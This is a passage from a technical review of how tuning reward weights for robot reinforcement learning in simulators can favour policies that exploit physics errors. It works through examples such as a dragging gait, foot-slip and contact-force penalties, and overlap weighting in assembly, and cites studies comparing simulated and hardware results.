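where Tᵢ is the real score, Bᵢ is the amount by which the simulator misjudges that particular policy, and Nᵢ is chance, such as the random starting point of training. Picking the largest Sᵢ favours large values of all three. Retraining each setting several times averages out Nᵢ. It leaves Bᵢ alone, and an exploit is a policy with a large positive Bᵢ that training has actively sought out.

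Experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest that a tuned reward can fit its training set-up very closely. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions in a small grid world where the agent must find food and water. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again by task score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a separate study, they asked 30 experts to design rewards for this task. Of the 22 whose results they could assess, 15 chose a final reward that did clearly worse than one of their own earlier attempts under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. The expert comparison is a lenient test for overfitting, and a grid world has no contact physics. Still, if changing the discount factor can reorder rewards this thoroughly, real contact forces plausibly could too.

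### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a related overestimate that arises within training. They treat the simulator's physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, as random draws from a distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with network parameters θ in the world described by ξ. Training can't cover every possible world, so it maximizes the average over n sampled ones:

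Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

The simulation optimization bias is

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

with both maxima taken over θ. The first term is the score that the best policy appears to have on the sampled worlds, averaged over many possible samples. The second is the highest average score that any single policy can reach across all worlds.

On average, the highest score on a sample of simulated worlds is at least as high as the true score of the policy that is truly best overall. This follows from Jensen's inequality, but it can also be shown directly. On any sample, the highest-scoring policy scores at least as high as the truly best one. The truly best policy's sampled score averages out to its true score, so the average of the highest sampled scores can't be lower than that. A single sample of unusually difficult worlds can still produce an underestimate. The bias is zero if the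 truly best policy is also best on every sample.

In a simple example, a robot arm will carry either light or heavy objects, with equal probability. A quick controller scores 1.0 with light objects and 0.4 with heavy ones, and a slow controller scores the reverse, so each has a true average of 0.7. An engineer who simulates one randomly chosen object always finds a controller that scores 1.0, which overstates its true average by 0.3. With two simulated objects, half of the samples contain two of the same kind, and the best score is again 1.0. The other half contain one of each, and the best score is 0.7. The best score therefore averages 0.85, which reduces the bias to 0.15. With 100 objects, the bias is about 0.02.

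Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected sample maximum never rises as simulated worlds are added. A policy's average score over n + 1 worlds equals the mean of its averages over the n + 1 smaller groups that each leave out one world. On the full set, one policy must serve all of these groups, so the best score is no higher than it would be if each group could have its own best policy. In their example, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and sets the spring to fly as low as possible. The bias shrinks steadily as the number of simulated worlds grows, but is still about 0.9 metres with 30 worlds.

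Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two real balancing machines, one with a ball on a tilting plate and one with a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single standard model solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. The researchers suspect the causes were a wrong friction value for the ball machine and effects such as a worn plastic gear in the cart. These are ordinary modelling errors, so the trials show that simulation greatly overestimated performance, but not that the policies exploited anything.

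The theorem assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the real robot is one of the worlds the distribution can produce. The thousands of simulated robots in a modern training run may differ in friction and mass, but they normally share one contact solver. If that solver lets sliding feet float above the floor, they float in every copy. The bias as defined can then be almost zero while the policy still fails on hardware. Sampling more worlds protects against fitting a policy to a few accidental parameter values, but it does not correct an error they all share.

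### Two gaits and one slip weight

An invented example shows how the two searches combine. A four-legged robot can learn two gaits in a simulator with fixed physics. The ordinary gait lifts its feet, and the dragging gait slides them along a floor whose simulated contact makes sliding too easy. The reward has two parts, a speed-tracking score between 0 and 1 and a penalty on foot slip with weight w:

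r = tracking − w × slip

In simulation, the ordinary gait scores 0.90 on tracking with a slip of 0.05. The dragging gait scores 0.97 with a slip of 0.40. Training prefers the dragging gait when

0.97 − 0.40w > 0.90 − 0.05w

which simplifies to 0.07 > 0.35w, or w < 0.2.

| Slip weight w | Reward, ordinary gait | Reward, dragging gait | Gait that training finds | Simulated tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
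| 0 | 0.900 | 0.970 | Dragging | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.930 | Dragging | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.890 | Either | 0.97 or 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.885 | 0.850 | Ordinary | 0.90 |

The weights are in a realistic range. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave speed tracking a weight of 5.0 and foot slip a weight of −1.0 on the Go1, and dividing both by 5 gives w = 0.2. (Landing exactly on the threshold is a coincidence, since the gaits are made up.)

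An engineer who compares weights by simulated tracking will choose a value below 0.2, because 0.97 beats 0.90. By that measure, the slip penalty lowers performance by 7 points and has no benefit. The inner search finds the dragging gait wherever the weights allow it, and the outer search then selects weights that allow it.

Suppose the real floor grips the sliding feet, so the dragging gait's real tracking is 0.10, while the ordinary gait keeps its 0.90. The ordinary gait is then better on hardware at every non-negative weight, and the threshold at 0.2 exists only in simulation. Every number in the table would be the same if the dragging gait's real tracking were 0.97, so no calculation based on these simulated scores could tell a harmless gait from a disastrous one.

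The simulated reward also doesn't show how much the robot's real performance depends on the threshold. When the engineer raises w from 0.19 to 0.21, the best simulated reward falls from 0.894 to 0.890, which would look like noise in a training log, but the robot's real tracking rises from 0.10 to 0.90.

The logged slip changes from 0.40 to 0.05, and an engineer who knew that sliding was suspect could act on that change, but the simulated tracking score gives no reason to do so. Random friction changes the calculation again, as a later section shows.

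### What people miss when they watch the simulation

Many engineers choose weights by watching the simulated robot instead of comparing scores. This catches some exploits. Most people would notice a robot dragging its feet, for example, and would probably raise the slip weight. But watching is also a form of selection, because the engineer rejects gaits that look wrong and keeps any exploits that look normal.

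Many contact errors are too small to see on screen. If a robot 60 cm long fills 600 pixels, a foot that has sunk 4 mm into the floor is out of place by four pixels, and the floor usually hides them. Video can also hide rapid reversals that a real motor would have to carry out. A policy that acts 50 times a second can reverse a command at every step, which shakes the joint 25 times a second. Video at 30 frames a second shows this as a slow tremor of 5 cycles a second, and at 25 frames a second the joint appears to stand still. The shaking can also be too small to notice, since a swing of 0.01 radians at the knee moves the end of a 20 cm lower leg by only 2 mm.

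*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small test of how well people can judge trained policies by eye. Two of its authors watched clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, but at only 0.36 on Assistax, where simulated robots care for patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The paper attributes the drop partly to quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force. One Assistax policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The weak correlation on HumanoidBench may be due to the benchmark's score rather than the raters, because a robot could score well on the walking task without walking properly. The raters weren't asked to spot physics errors,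 so the study is only indirect evidence about exploits.

### Penalties that inherit the simulator's errors

Penalizing an invisible error requires measuring it, and the measurement normally comes from the same simulator. The reward for the quadruped Spot in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) penalizes slip only while the simulator registers contact. If the simulator misses a foot's contact, as with the floating foot in the previous section, that foot can slide without penalty.

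In the two-gait example, suppose the simulator misses three quarters of the dragging gait's contact, so that its measured slip is 0.10 instead of 0.40. The threshold rises to 0.07 ÷ 0.05 = 1.4, seven times its earlier value. If the simulator misses seven eighths, the measured slip is 0.05, the same as for the ordinary gait, and no slip weight can make training favour lifted feet. The engineer also loses a possible warning, because the log shows the same slip for both gaits.

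Force readings can be wrong too. NVIDIA's *Omniverse™ Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations* lists two force readouts for jointed robots, one for links and one for joints, that the company is withdrawing because they reported incorrect or implausible values. It recommends other readouts instead. NVIDIA doesn't say on the page whether the values were too high or too low, or whether any published reward relied on them. If a reading were too low in certain postures, a penalty based on it would steer training towards those postures.

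### When the argument fails

Tuning weights on simulated results produces exploits only if the simulator's errors favour a behaviour the policy can learn. If the simulator overstates every gait's speed by 5%, it still ranks the gaits correctly, so weight tuning and policy training choose the same policy as they would with correct physics. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) defines the ideal case as one where the best policy in simulation is also the best in reality. A simulator can meet this standard without predicting motion accurately.

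Physics errors can also make a behaviour perform worse in simulation than it would on hardware. If the simulated floor is more slippery than the real one, a sliding gait may lose speed in training, and the trained policy will step more carefully than it needs to. This sacrifices some performance, but the robot doesn't depend on the error to work.

Training might also never find the dragging gait. The robot's legs may be unable to produce it, another reward term may rule it out, or training may settle on the ordinary gait first. It is hard to know in advance whether training will find the dragging gait, because that depends on the weights, how long training runs, and chance.

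## What do the documented failures show?

The Go1 policy that fell at the start line in Ma and colleagues' test had learned a gait much like the hypothetical dragging gait in the two-gait example. In Isaac Gym, it reached 1.83 m/s with three feet and the hip dragging on the ground. The policy that ran successfully on the robot was slower in simulation, at 1.70 m/s, and reached 1.21 m/s on hardware.

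Both policies came from a *Eureka*-style search in which GPT-4 wrote and revised rewards for running at 2 m/s. For the slower policy, Ma and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt, asking for a level torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. They also mentioned that the policy would run on a real robot. Neither policy trained with randomized physics.

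Adding safety terms to a finished reward instead would have meant balancing them against the other terms by hand, and a safety term with too large a weight can make the robot overly cautious.

The safety instruction changed the rewards that GPT-4 wrote, but not how the search chose among them. Both searches ranked candidates by simulated speed alone, scoring each time step as exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed. At their average speeds, the dragging policy scores about 0.89 and the other about 0.70.

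### The two reward formulas

Without the safety instruction, the final reward was a sum of three terms:

r = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖

Here Δa is the change in motor commands since the last step, and ω is the body's angular velocity. With the instruction, the final reward was a product of five terms:

r = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|z − 0.34|) × exp(−5‖g − g₀‖) × L × exp(−0.1‖Δa‖)

In this formula, z is the height of the torso, g is the direction of gravity relative to the body, and g₀ is that direction when the body is level. L is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise.

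The first formula doesn't depend on height, tilt or which parts of the robot touch the ground. It penalizes rotation, but a robot that leans at a constant angle with its hip on the floor isn't rotating. Under the second formula, the robot keeps 61% of the reward if its torso sags by 10 cm, 42% if it tilts by 10°, and about a quarter if it does both. Running at 1.83 m/s instead of 1.70 m/s raises the reward by 14%, but a sag of 2.6 cm cancels that gain.

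Given these numbers, the second reward plausibly ruled out the dragging gait, but we can't tell which difference between the two rewards mattered. The formulas differ in their terms, the shape of the speed score, and whether they add or multiply, so the comparison isn't a sweep of one coefficient. It also uses only one final reward from each search. Another search without the safety instruction might have produced a safer reward by chance.

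The physics error is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues write in a caption that the behaviour "exploits the simulation" but don't name the error. Isaac Gym's engine, PhysX, enforces the Signorini condition, so the floating feet caused by convex relaxation are an unlikely explanation. The simulated floor may have resisted the dragging hip too little. The gait may instead have depended on the exact friction used in training, which would make this an ordinary modelling error.

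A policy can work on hardware despite a large physics error in simulation. Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball. Their simulator couldn't model a soft ball, so they trained the policy on a rigid one. The policy stayed on the simulated ball for 10.7 seconds on average and on the real one for 15.4 seconds. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the simulation included random pushes and a person held the real robot on a horizontal tether.

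### Hard landings and abrupt commands

In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021) trained Solo8, a small four-legged robot, to hop and bound in the PyBullet simulator. In the first stage of training, the reward measured how closely the robot followed a computed demonstration, including the position and speed of its body and joints. The resulting policies performed the motion in simulation, but on hardware the robot stood still, shook, or landed with severe impacts.

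Bogdanovic and colleagues argue that a policy that does well in simulation by landing hard is exploiting weaknesses in the simulator's contact model. They don't say what these weaknesses are, but one may be a lack of bounce. Bullet produced too little bounce in Acosta and colleagues' tests with a tossed cube. If the same is true of Solo8's feet, a simulated foot could stay on the ground after a hard landing where a real one would rebound.

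In the second stage of training, they added a penalty on the total force on the feet:

r = −k ΣFᵢ if ΣFᵢ > F_limit, and 0 otherwise

The retrained policy worked on the robot. It settled into hops of about 0.5 metres, and even after a drop from 1 metre the contact forces barely exceeded those of its normal hops. (The feet had no force sensors, so the researchers estimated the forces from the motor torques.)

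But the second stage also moved the ground up or down by as much as 5 cm, varied its friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0, and started the robot in a wider range of positions. It replaced the demonstration reward with a direct reward for hopping, and added terms for posture and smooth torques. Any of these changes could have helped the policy transfer, and the experiments don't include a second-stage policy trained without the force penalty.

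One of the first-stage failures looks more like a loophole in the reward. Some bounding policies reproduced the body's rocking motion while keeping all four feet on the ground, so the researchers added a reward for having only the front feet, only the back feet, or no feet touching the ground.

The same team had encountered a different problem with a one-legged hopper. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019), Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti trained policies in PyBullet to choose a target position and a stiffness for each joint. The basic reward favoured height and penalized large forces and abrupt torques. In early hardware tests, policies changed their commands so quickly that they caused oscillations in the real leg. The team attributed this to policies' ability to exploit idealized rigid-body dynamics. The simulator left out flexing parts, some of the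 friction and the effects of the transmission, and it assumed that motors respond without delay.

The choice of stiffness also made it harder to tell policies apart by their reward. The motor torque is roughly

τ = K(q_target − q) − Dq̇

where q is the joint angle, K the stiffness and D the damping. A stiffness of 10 with a target 0.1 radians away gives the same torque as a stiffness of 1 with a target 1 radian away. If a disturbance then moves the joint by 0.05 radians, the torque changes by half in the first case and by only a twentieth in the second. Two policies can therefore earn the same reward in an undisturbed simulation and react very differently on a robot.

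Bogdanovic and colleagues penalized the squared distance between each target position and the position the joint reached one step later. In simulation, the best policies hopped about equally well with or without this penalty. On hardware, all six policies they evaluated hopped repeatedly on the first attempt.

That record is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems, because five of the six policies used a fixed stiffness, and the penalty had hardly changed the commands of such policies in simulation. The six also exclude policies with a fixed stiffness of 6 or more, which were unstable on the robot. The early oscillations happened on hardware, but the paper gives no hardware measurements for policies trained without the penalty.

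### Removing a single reward term

Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *ResMimic*, come closer to testing one weight. They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, to lift and carry objects by following recorded human motions. Training took place in Isaac Gym, followed by tests in MuJoCo and on the robot. Most of the reward measured how closely the robot and the object followed the recording. An extra contact reward encouraged the robot to touch the object with the right parts of its body:

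r = Σ cᵢ exp(−λ/fᵢ)

For each body part, cᵢ is 1 if that part is close to the object in the recording and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is the contact force. If a part should touch the object but doesn't, it gets no reward. A force equal to λ gives 37% of the maximum reward, and a force ten times as large gives 90%.

Without the contact reward, the robot lifted a box with only its wrists and hands. This could succeed in Isaac Gym, but it failed in MuJoCo and on the real robot. The full method, which includes the contact reward, succeeded in 92.5% of MuJoCo trials, averaged over four tasks.

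Removing a term is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the comparison shows that this part of the reward affected transfer, but not that the wrist lift was an exploit. The lift's failure in a second simulator suggests that it depended on something specific to contacts in Isaac Gym, but Zhao and colleagues don't identify what. A lift with the hands alone is also less secure. Two hands pressing on the sides of a 4.5 kg box, a load the robot managed in one demonstration, must each apply about 44 newtons to hold it if the friction coefficient is 0.5, and 55 newtons if it is 0.4. A modest error in the simulated friction could therefore make the box slip even if the policy exploited no flaw in the simulator.

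In a more recent example, *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports success rates for robotic assembly policies that controlled a UR5e, an industrial arm, from camera images.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threading a nut onto a bolt | 89% | 37.5% (18 of 48) |
| Inserting a rod into a hole | 93% | 61% (30 of 49) |
| Fitting a gear | 96% | 94% (47 of 50) |

Policies that exploited the simulator's contact dynamics transferred worse than ones that grasped the part and inserted it cleanly. The researchers also stopped the arm from dropping the nut by changing both the success reward and the scaling of the arm's movements, so the reward change alone may not have fixed the problem. The simulated camera images also differed from real ones, so the table can't show how much of each gap came from exploits.

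### Precautions against exploits

Some researchers add reward terms to prevent exploits but don't describe a policy that exploited the simulator. Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, trained a G1 humanoid in Isaac Gym to imitate people in phone videos. Their reward includes two penalties "to discourage exploiting simulator physics", but they don't specify which two.

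The reward table lists five penalties. Two limit the motor commands, and another keeps joints inside their range. The last two penalize collisions involving certain body parts, with a weight of −1, and foot speed during contact, with a weight of −100. These two are probably the intended pair, although the joint-range penalty could be one of them. The table labels the foot penalty "stationary foot contact", but the formula penalizes feet that move while touching the ground. A foot sliding at 1 m/s lowers the reward by 100, while perfect tracking of the joint angles adds 120.

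They also set a 0.1 m/s limit on how fast the simulator's solver could push overlapping bodies apart, because reconstructed scenes sometimes overlapped with the robot's body. In the earlier example of a robot with its feet 4 mm deep in the floor, this limit would cut the rise from 3.3 cm to about half a millimetre.

The real G1 climbed stairs, crossed rough ground, and sat down on chairs and stood up again. Allshire and colleagues concluded from repeated hardware trials that two other choices were critical: letting the robot stray further from the reference motion before ending a training episode, and adding realistic physical disturbances. They didn't compare policies trained with and without the two anti-exploit penalties, so the robot's success is only weak evidence that those penalties were necessary.

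Ma and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained a robot hand to rotate a cube, and this time they named the simulator artifact. Isaac Gym sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds for the cube, so they set a target of only 0.25 radians per second. If the reward were proportional to speed, one false reading of 50 radians per second would earn as much as 200 time steps at the target. The final reward keeps increasing past the target speed but levels off at 1.25, five times the reward at the target. Ma and colleagues don't describe any policy that learned to cause the false readings.

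Other policies never reach a robot because researchers judge them unsuitable. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) includes a comparison with rewards that other researchers had designed for animated characters. These rewards ignore requirements for real robots, such as smooth motion, so the paper rules out real-world use of the resulting policies. This is sensible because robots are expensive, but it leaves few hardware results for the policies most likely to fail.

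### Errors that researchers traced

There is little doubt about the physics error in some older cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve designs and controllers in software. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes. The score often measures a single quantity, such as distance travelled, so there may be no weights to tune.

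In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and selected them for swimming. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats rates of change as constant during each time step, so its errors grow as motion gets faster. For an ideal spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, the simplest form of the method multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²Δt² at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, an oscillation at 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps, but one at 10 radians per second gains 170%. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and used the energy this error added to move quickly through the water. Others evolved to jump by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air.

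Nick Cheney and colleagues found another exploit when they evolved soft robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the larger steps let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate and drift along the ground. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

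Neither account includes a hardware test, so they are evidence about simulators rather than robots. They identify the errors more firmly than the robot papers above, because the researchers found the fault in the code and fixed it. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are.

Singh traced a modern failure to missing data. The 10,000 rows of recorded motion used to rebuild the neural-network simulators contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. In the simulators built from a single network, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the conventional physics engine. Their states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a good published policy. The policies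 exploited a gap in the simulator's training data, and Singh's diagnosis doesn't involve the reward weights.

A change in the reward can also cause bad behaviour without any physics error. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid and removed the penalty on waist rotation for rough terrain. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit on every time step. With no reward term for the waist, even a slight advantage in twisting it could push the joint to its stop. This policy still logged a higher reward than a corrected one (27.4 versus 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% of cases versus 5.3%).

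The same humanoid also drifted slowly forward when told to stand still. Bora traced the drift to the shape of the speed reward, which still gave 85% of full credit at 0.2 m/s. The drift could easily be mistaken for creep in the contact solver, but adding a penalty proportional to drift speed reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s with no change to the contact model. The project did not use a real robot, so the effect of either fault on hardware is unknown.

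### How many cases isolate the weights?

Five of the cases above include a physical robot and a claim or strong suggestion that policies exploited the simulator.

| Case | Problem on the robot | Physics error | Difference in the version that worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 running, Ma and colleagues | Fell at the start line | Not named | The whole reward formula |
| Solo8 hopping and bounding, Bogdanovic and colleagues | Stood still, shook or landed hard | Contact model, no further detail | Reward, starting positions, ground height and friction |
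| One-legged hopper, Bogdanovic and colleagues | Oscillated | Several missing effects, not tested separately | An added penalty, without a controlled hardware comparison |
| G1 lifting a box, Zhao and colleagues | Failed to lift it | Not named | One reward term |
| UR5e assembly, *A Balanced Data Diet* | Lower success rate | Contact dynamics, no further detail | Cleaner grasping and insertion |

None of them isolates a reward weight as the cause of an exploit that failed on hardware. Such a case would need two policies that differ only in one weight, a hardware test of both, and an identified physics error that only one of them relied on. The box-lifting case meets the first two conditions most closely, but it compares only the presence and absence of a term, and the physics error is unknown. (A navigation robot that slid along simulated walls, described in a later section, is a further case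 of exploitation, but its remedy was a change to the simulator.)

The lack of a clean case is only weak evidence that tuning seldom causes exploits, because researchers rarely publish failed tuning runs. Lehman and colleagues say that most of the surprising results in their field had gone unpublished, partly because researchers saw them as distractions from the intended experiment. A robotics paper normally presents the final reward table and omits the earlier weights and the policies they produced. Ma and colleagues are unusual in reporting many failures on hardware, including two experiments with poorly chosen physics ranges in which 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously.

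Bora gives a rare account of failed tuning in simulation. The humanoid was supposed to lift one leg and balance on the other. Seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration each improved the quantity they targeted, but the robot never balanced. The fault was in the reference pose, which placed the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so no choice of weights could have made the robot balance in that pose. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of where it needed to be.

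## Which reward terms discourage exploits, and what do they cost?

A reward can penalize a simulation artifact directly, such as the depth to which objects overlap, or it can penalize behaviour that tends to rely on one, such as sliding feet. The best-documented direct penalty comes from robotic assembly. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in Isaac Gym to push pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. Their simulator took 120 physics steps a second, so a peg moving at 0.1 m/s covered 0.8 mm per step, more than the clearance, and could be inside the wall of the hole before the contact solver reacted.

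### Weighting the return by overlap

Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, begins with 1,000 sample points on and inside the plug, the part that goes into the socket. The program converts these points to the socket's coordinates and finds the ones that lie inside the socket's solid material. It measures how far each of them is from the surface, and the largest distance is the interpenetration d. If d is more than 1 mm, the program leaves the episode out of the policy update. Otherwise, it multiplies the episode's return G by a factor that falls as the overlap deepens:

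G × (1 − tanh(d/ε))

The scale ε sets how quickly the factor falls. With ε = 1 mm, for example, an overlap of 0.1 mm leaves 90% of the return, 0.5 mm leaves 54%, and 1 mm leaves 24%. (The paper's text and pseudocode define d as the deepest overlap, but its reward table calls it a mean.)

A multiplier like this penalizes overlap only when the return is positive. The main reward in *IndustReal* is the negative logarithm of the plug's average distance from its target position, which is positive whenever that distance is less than one unit of length. If the reward were made mostly of penalties, the return would be negative, and the multiplier would reward overlap by shrinking it toward zero.

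Tang and colleagues trained peg insertion with four versions of the update: no overlap information, the 1 mm filter alone, the weighting alone, and both together. They tested each version in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They counted successes under several overlap limits, from less than 0.5 mm to no limit. The filter and weighting together succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit. None of the other versions exceeded 40% under either the strictest limit or no limit.

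Surprisingly, the policy trained without overlap information scored badly even on the loose count, which allowed overlap. If it had learned to push pegs through walls, it should have scored well there. The update therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping misleading episodes out of training, and the comparison doesn't show that it removed a successful exploit.

Tang and colleagues don't explain why neither the filter nor the weighting works alone. The filter may fail because it gives full credit for an overlap of 0.9 mm, and the weighting may fail because it still lets the policy learn from episodes in which the simulated physics had failed.

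This comparison took place entirely in simulation. On a real arm, the insertion policies succeeded in 100 of 120 attempts with pegs, gears and electrical connectors, but all had trained with the full update. The paper compares the robot's accuracy with and without another component, which changes how the arm carries out the policy's commands, but it has no hardware trials of a policy trained without the overlap update. The update's contribution to transfer is therefore unknown.

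The overlap check also covers only the plug and socket, so a policy could still benefit if the simulated fingers sank into the plug and held it more firmly than real fingers would. On the robot, when a plug failed to enter its socket at all, it was almost always because the plug had slipped in the gripper. Tang and colleagues suspect that the gripper was too weak. That may fully explain the slipping, but the check would not have detected an unrealistically firm grip in simulation.

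### What later assembly work kept

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) kept the overlap update when it extended the work to 100 pairs of parts. It measured overlap at every time step and moved the success bonus outside the weighting. As the formula is written, when a plug cuts through the socket's wall, the policy loses some of the reward for getting closer but still receives the full success bonus if the plug arrives.

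The older *IndustReal* recipe averaged 38% success across these 100 assemblies in simulation. Adding a reward for following disassembly paths in reverse raised the average to 81.5%, so for most parts the overlap update was not enough by itself. On hardware, the policies for individual assemblies succeeded in 86.5% of 200 trials. All 500 hardware trials in *AutoMate* tested finished policies, so they don't isolate the effect of the update either.

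*Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) also keeps an overlap factor, which multiplies the entire reward, including the success reward. It describes such overlaps as rare and leaves hardware deployment to future work.

High simulated success with these methods doesn't guarantee transfer to hardware. In *SPARR*, Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) followed the *AutoMate* approach and picked ten assemblies on which the policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. Half an hour of further learning on the real robot raised success to between 95% and 100%, a relative improvement of 38.4%, so the original policies must have succeeded roughly 70% of the time there. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop from simulation to differences in dynamics and errors in the estimated positions of the parts. They describe the simulated reward as one for imitating disassembly paths,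 without mentioning overlap, so the drop isn't a test of the overlap update.

Another approach is to reduce the physics error itself. *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes no overlap term. Its reward for peg insertion gives 1 point when the peg first enters the hole and 1 more when it is fully seated. The team worked on the collision shapes instead. Automatic methods for building a hole from simple convex pieces tend to leave solid material inside it, so in tests even a perfectly aligned peg jammed or stopped at the rim. The team wrote a generator whose only error is to make the hole slightly too wide. For a round hole with 0.5 mm of clearance, approximated with 16 flat sides, this adds about 0.01 mm of room at the corners.

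They also ran the physics at 1,000 steps a second, so a peg moving at 0.1 m/s covers only 0.1 mm per step. The resulting policy inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials (73%) without a camera, a force sensor or any information about where the hole was. The peg policies in *IndustReal* succeeded 77% of the time but received the hole's position to within 2 mm along each horizontal axis, so the two rates can't be compared directly. The 73% result shows that a policy can transfer without an overlap penalty if the simulated contact is accurate enough.

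A limit on contact force has a practical advantage over a limit on overlap, because force also exists on the real robot. *FORGE* (2024) penalizes only the force F above a threshold:

r = −β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_limit)

The policy receives F_limit as an input, so an engineer can change the limit without retraining. In a simulator where contact force grows with overlap, the force penalty also discourages deep overlaps. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) bases its peg-insertion training on this penalty.

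*HydroShear* (2026) switches off its contact penalty while the peg is going into the hole, because penalizing all contact would discourage insertion. But gentle contact doesn't have to reduce success. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports that its policies succeeded more often and with lower peak forces when the hole was slightly out of place. One policy, trained in simulation on a single hexagonal part, succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks.

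### Penalties for walking robots

Rewards for walking usually penalize behaviour instead of measuring simulation artifacts. The table shows seven terms from the reward that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for the Go1. They present the terms as aids to a smooth and safe gait. The last column lists simulation errors that each term could discourage a policy from exploiting.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Simulation error |
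|---|---|---|---|
| Foot slip | Foot speed during contact | −1.0 | Creep, wrong friction in sliding contacts |
| Foot force | Σ Fᵢ² | −0.00002 | Landings with too little bounce |
| Change of command | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ | −1.5 | Motors that respond instantly |
| Joint acceleration | ‖q̈‖ | −0.0002 | Missing motor and gearbox inertia |
| Joint torque | ‖τ‖ | −0.0005 | Motors that are too strong |
| Foot clearance | exp(−Σ(hᵢ − 0.08 m)) | 5.0 | Feet that glide just above the floor |
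| Air time | Σ(tᵢ − 0.175 s) | 5.0 | Energy gained from short, sliding touches |

(As printed, the clearance formula pays more for feet below 8 cm, so the program presumably uses the size of the error instead.)

#### Foot slip

Whether a slip penalty catches creep depends on its formula. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Quadruped Robot with Twisting Waist for Flexible Motions*, square the foot's horizontal speed:

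r = −k Σ Cᵢ‖vᵢ‖²

Cᵢ is 1 if foot i is touching the ground and 0 otherwise. With the same weight, the squared penalty equals the unsquared one when a foot slips at 1 m/s. When a foot creeps at 5 mm/s, the squared penalty is 200 times smaller, only 0.000025 per time step for a weight of 1. It therefore discourages skidding but has almost no effect on creep. Raising the weight enough to stop the creep would penalize every ordinary slip very heavily.

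#### Contact force

Squaring the foot force penalises hard landings heavily, since a force of 300 newtons incurs nine times the penalty of 100 newtons. It also favours spreading the load over more feet. With the reward weight in the table, a 12 kg robot loses about 0.07 per time step when standing on four feet and 0.14 when balanced on two during a trot. That difference is negligible next to a reward of up to 5 for tracking speed. If the reward weight were fifty times larger, the difference would be about 3.5, and training might favour a shuffle that keeps all four feet on the floor.

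A threshold like the one in *FORGE* avoids this problem because ordinary loads incur no penalty. The penalty that Bogdanovic and colleagues used for Solo8 also had a threshold, but it applied to the whole force once the robot crossed the limit, so the penalty jumped at that point.

#### Change of command

This term discourages the rapid chatter that works only with ideal motors. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz scale the Go1's commands so that one unit moves a joint's target by 0.2 radians. If a policy moves one target back and forth by 0.02 radians at every step, it loses 0.15 per step, or 3% of the reward for perfect speed tracking. The chatter would still raise the total reward if it increased the tracking reward by more than that amount.

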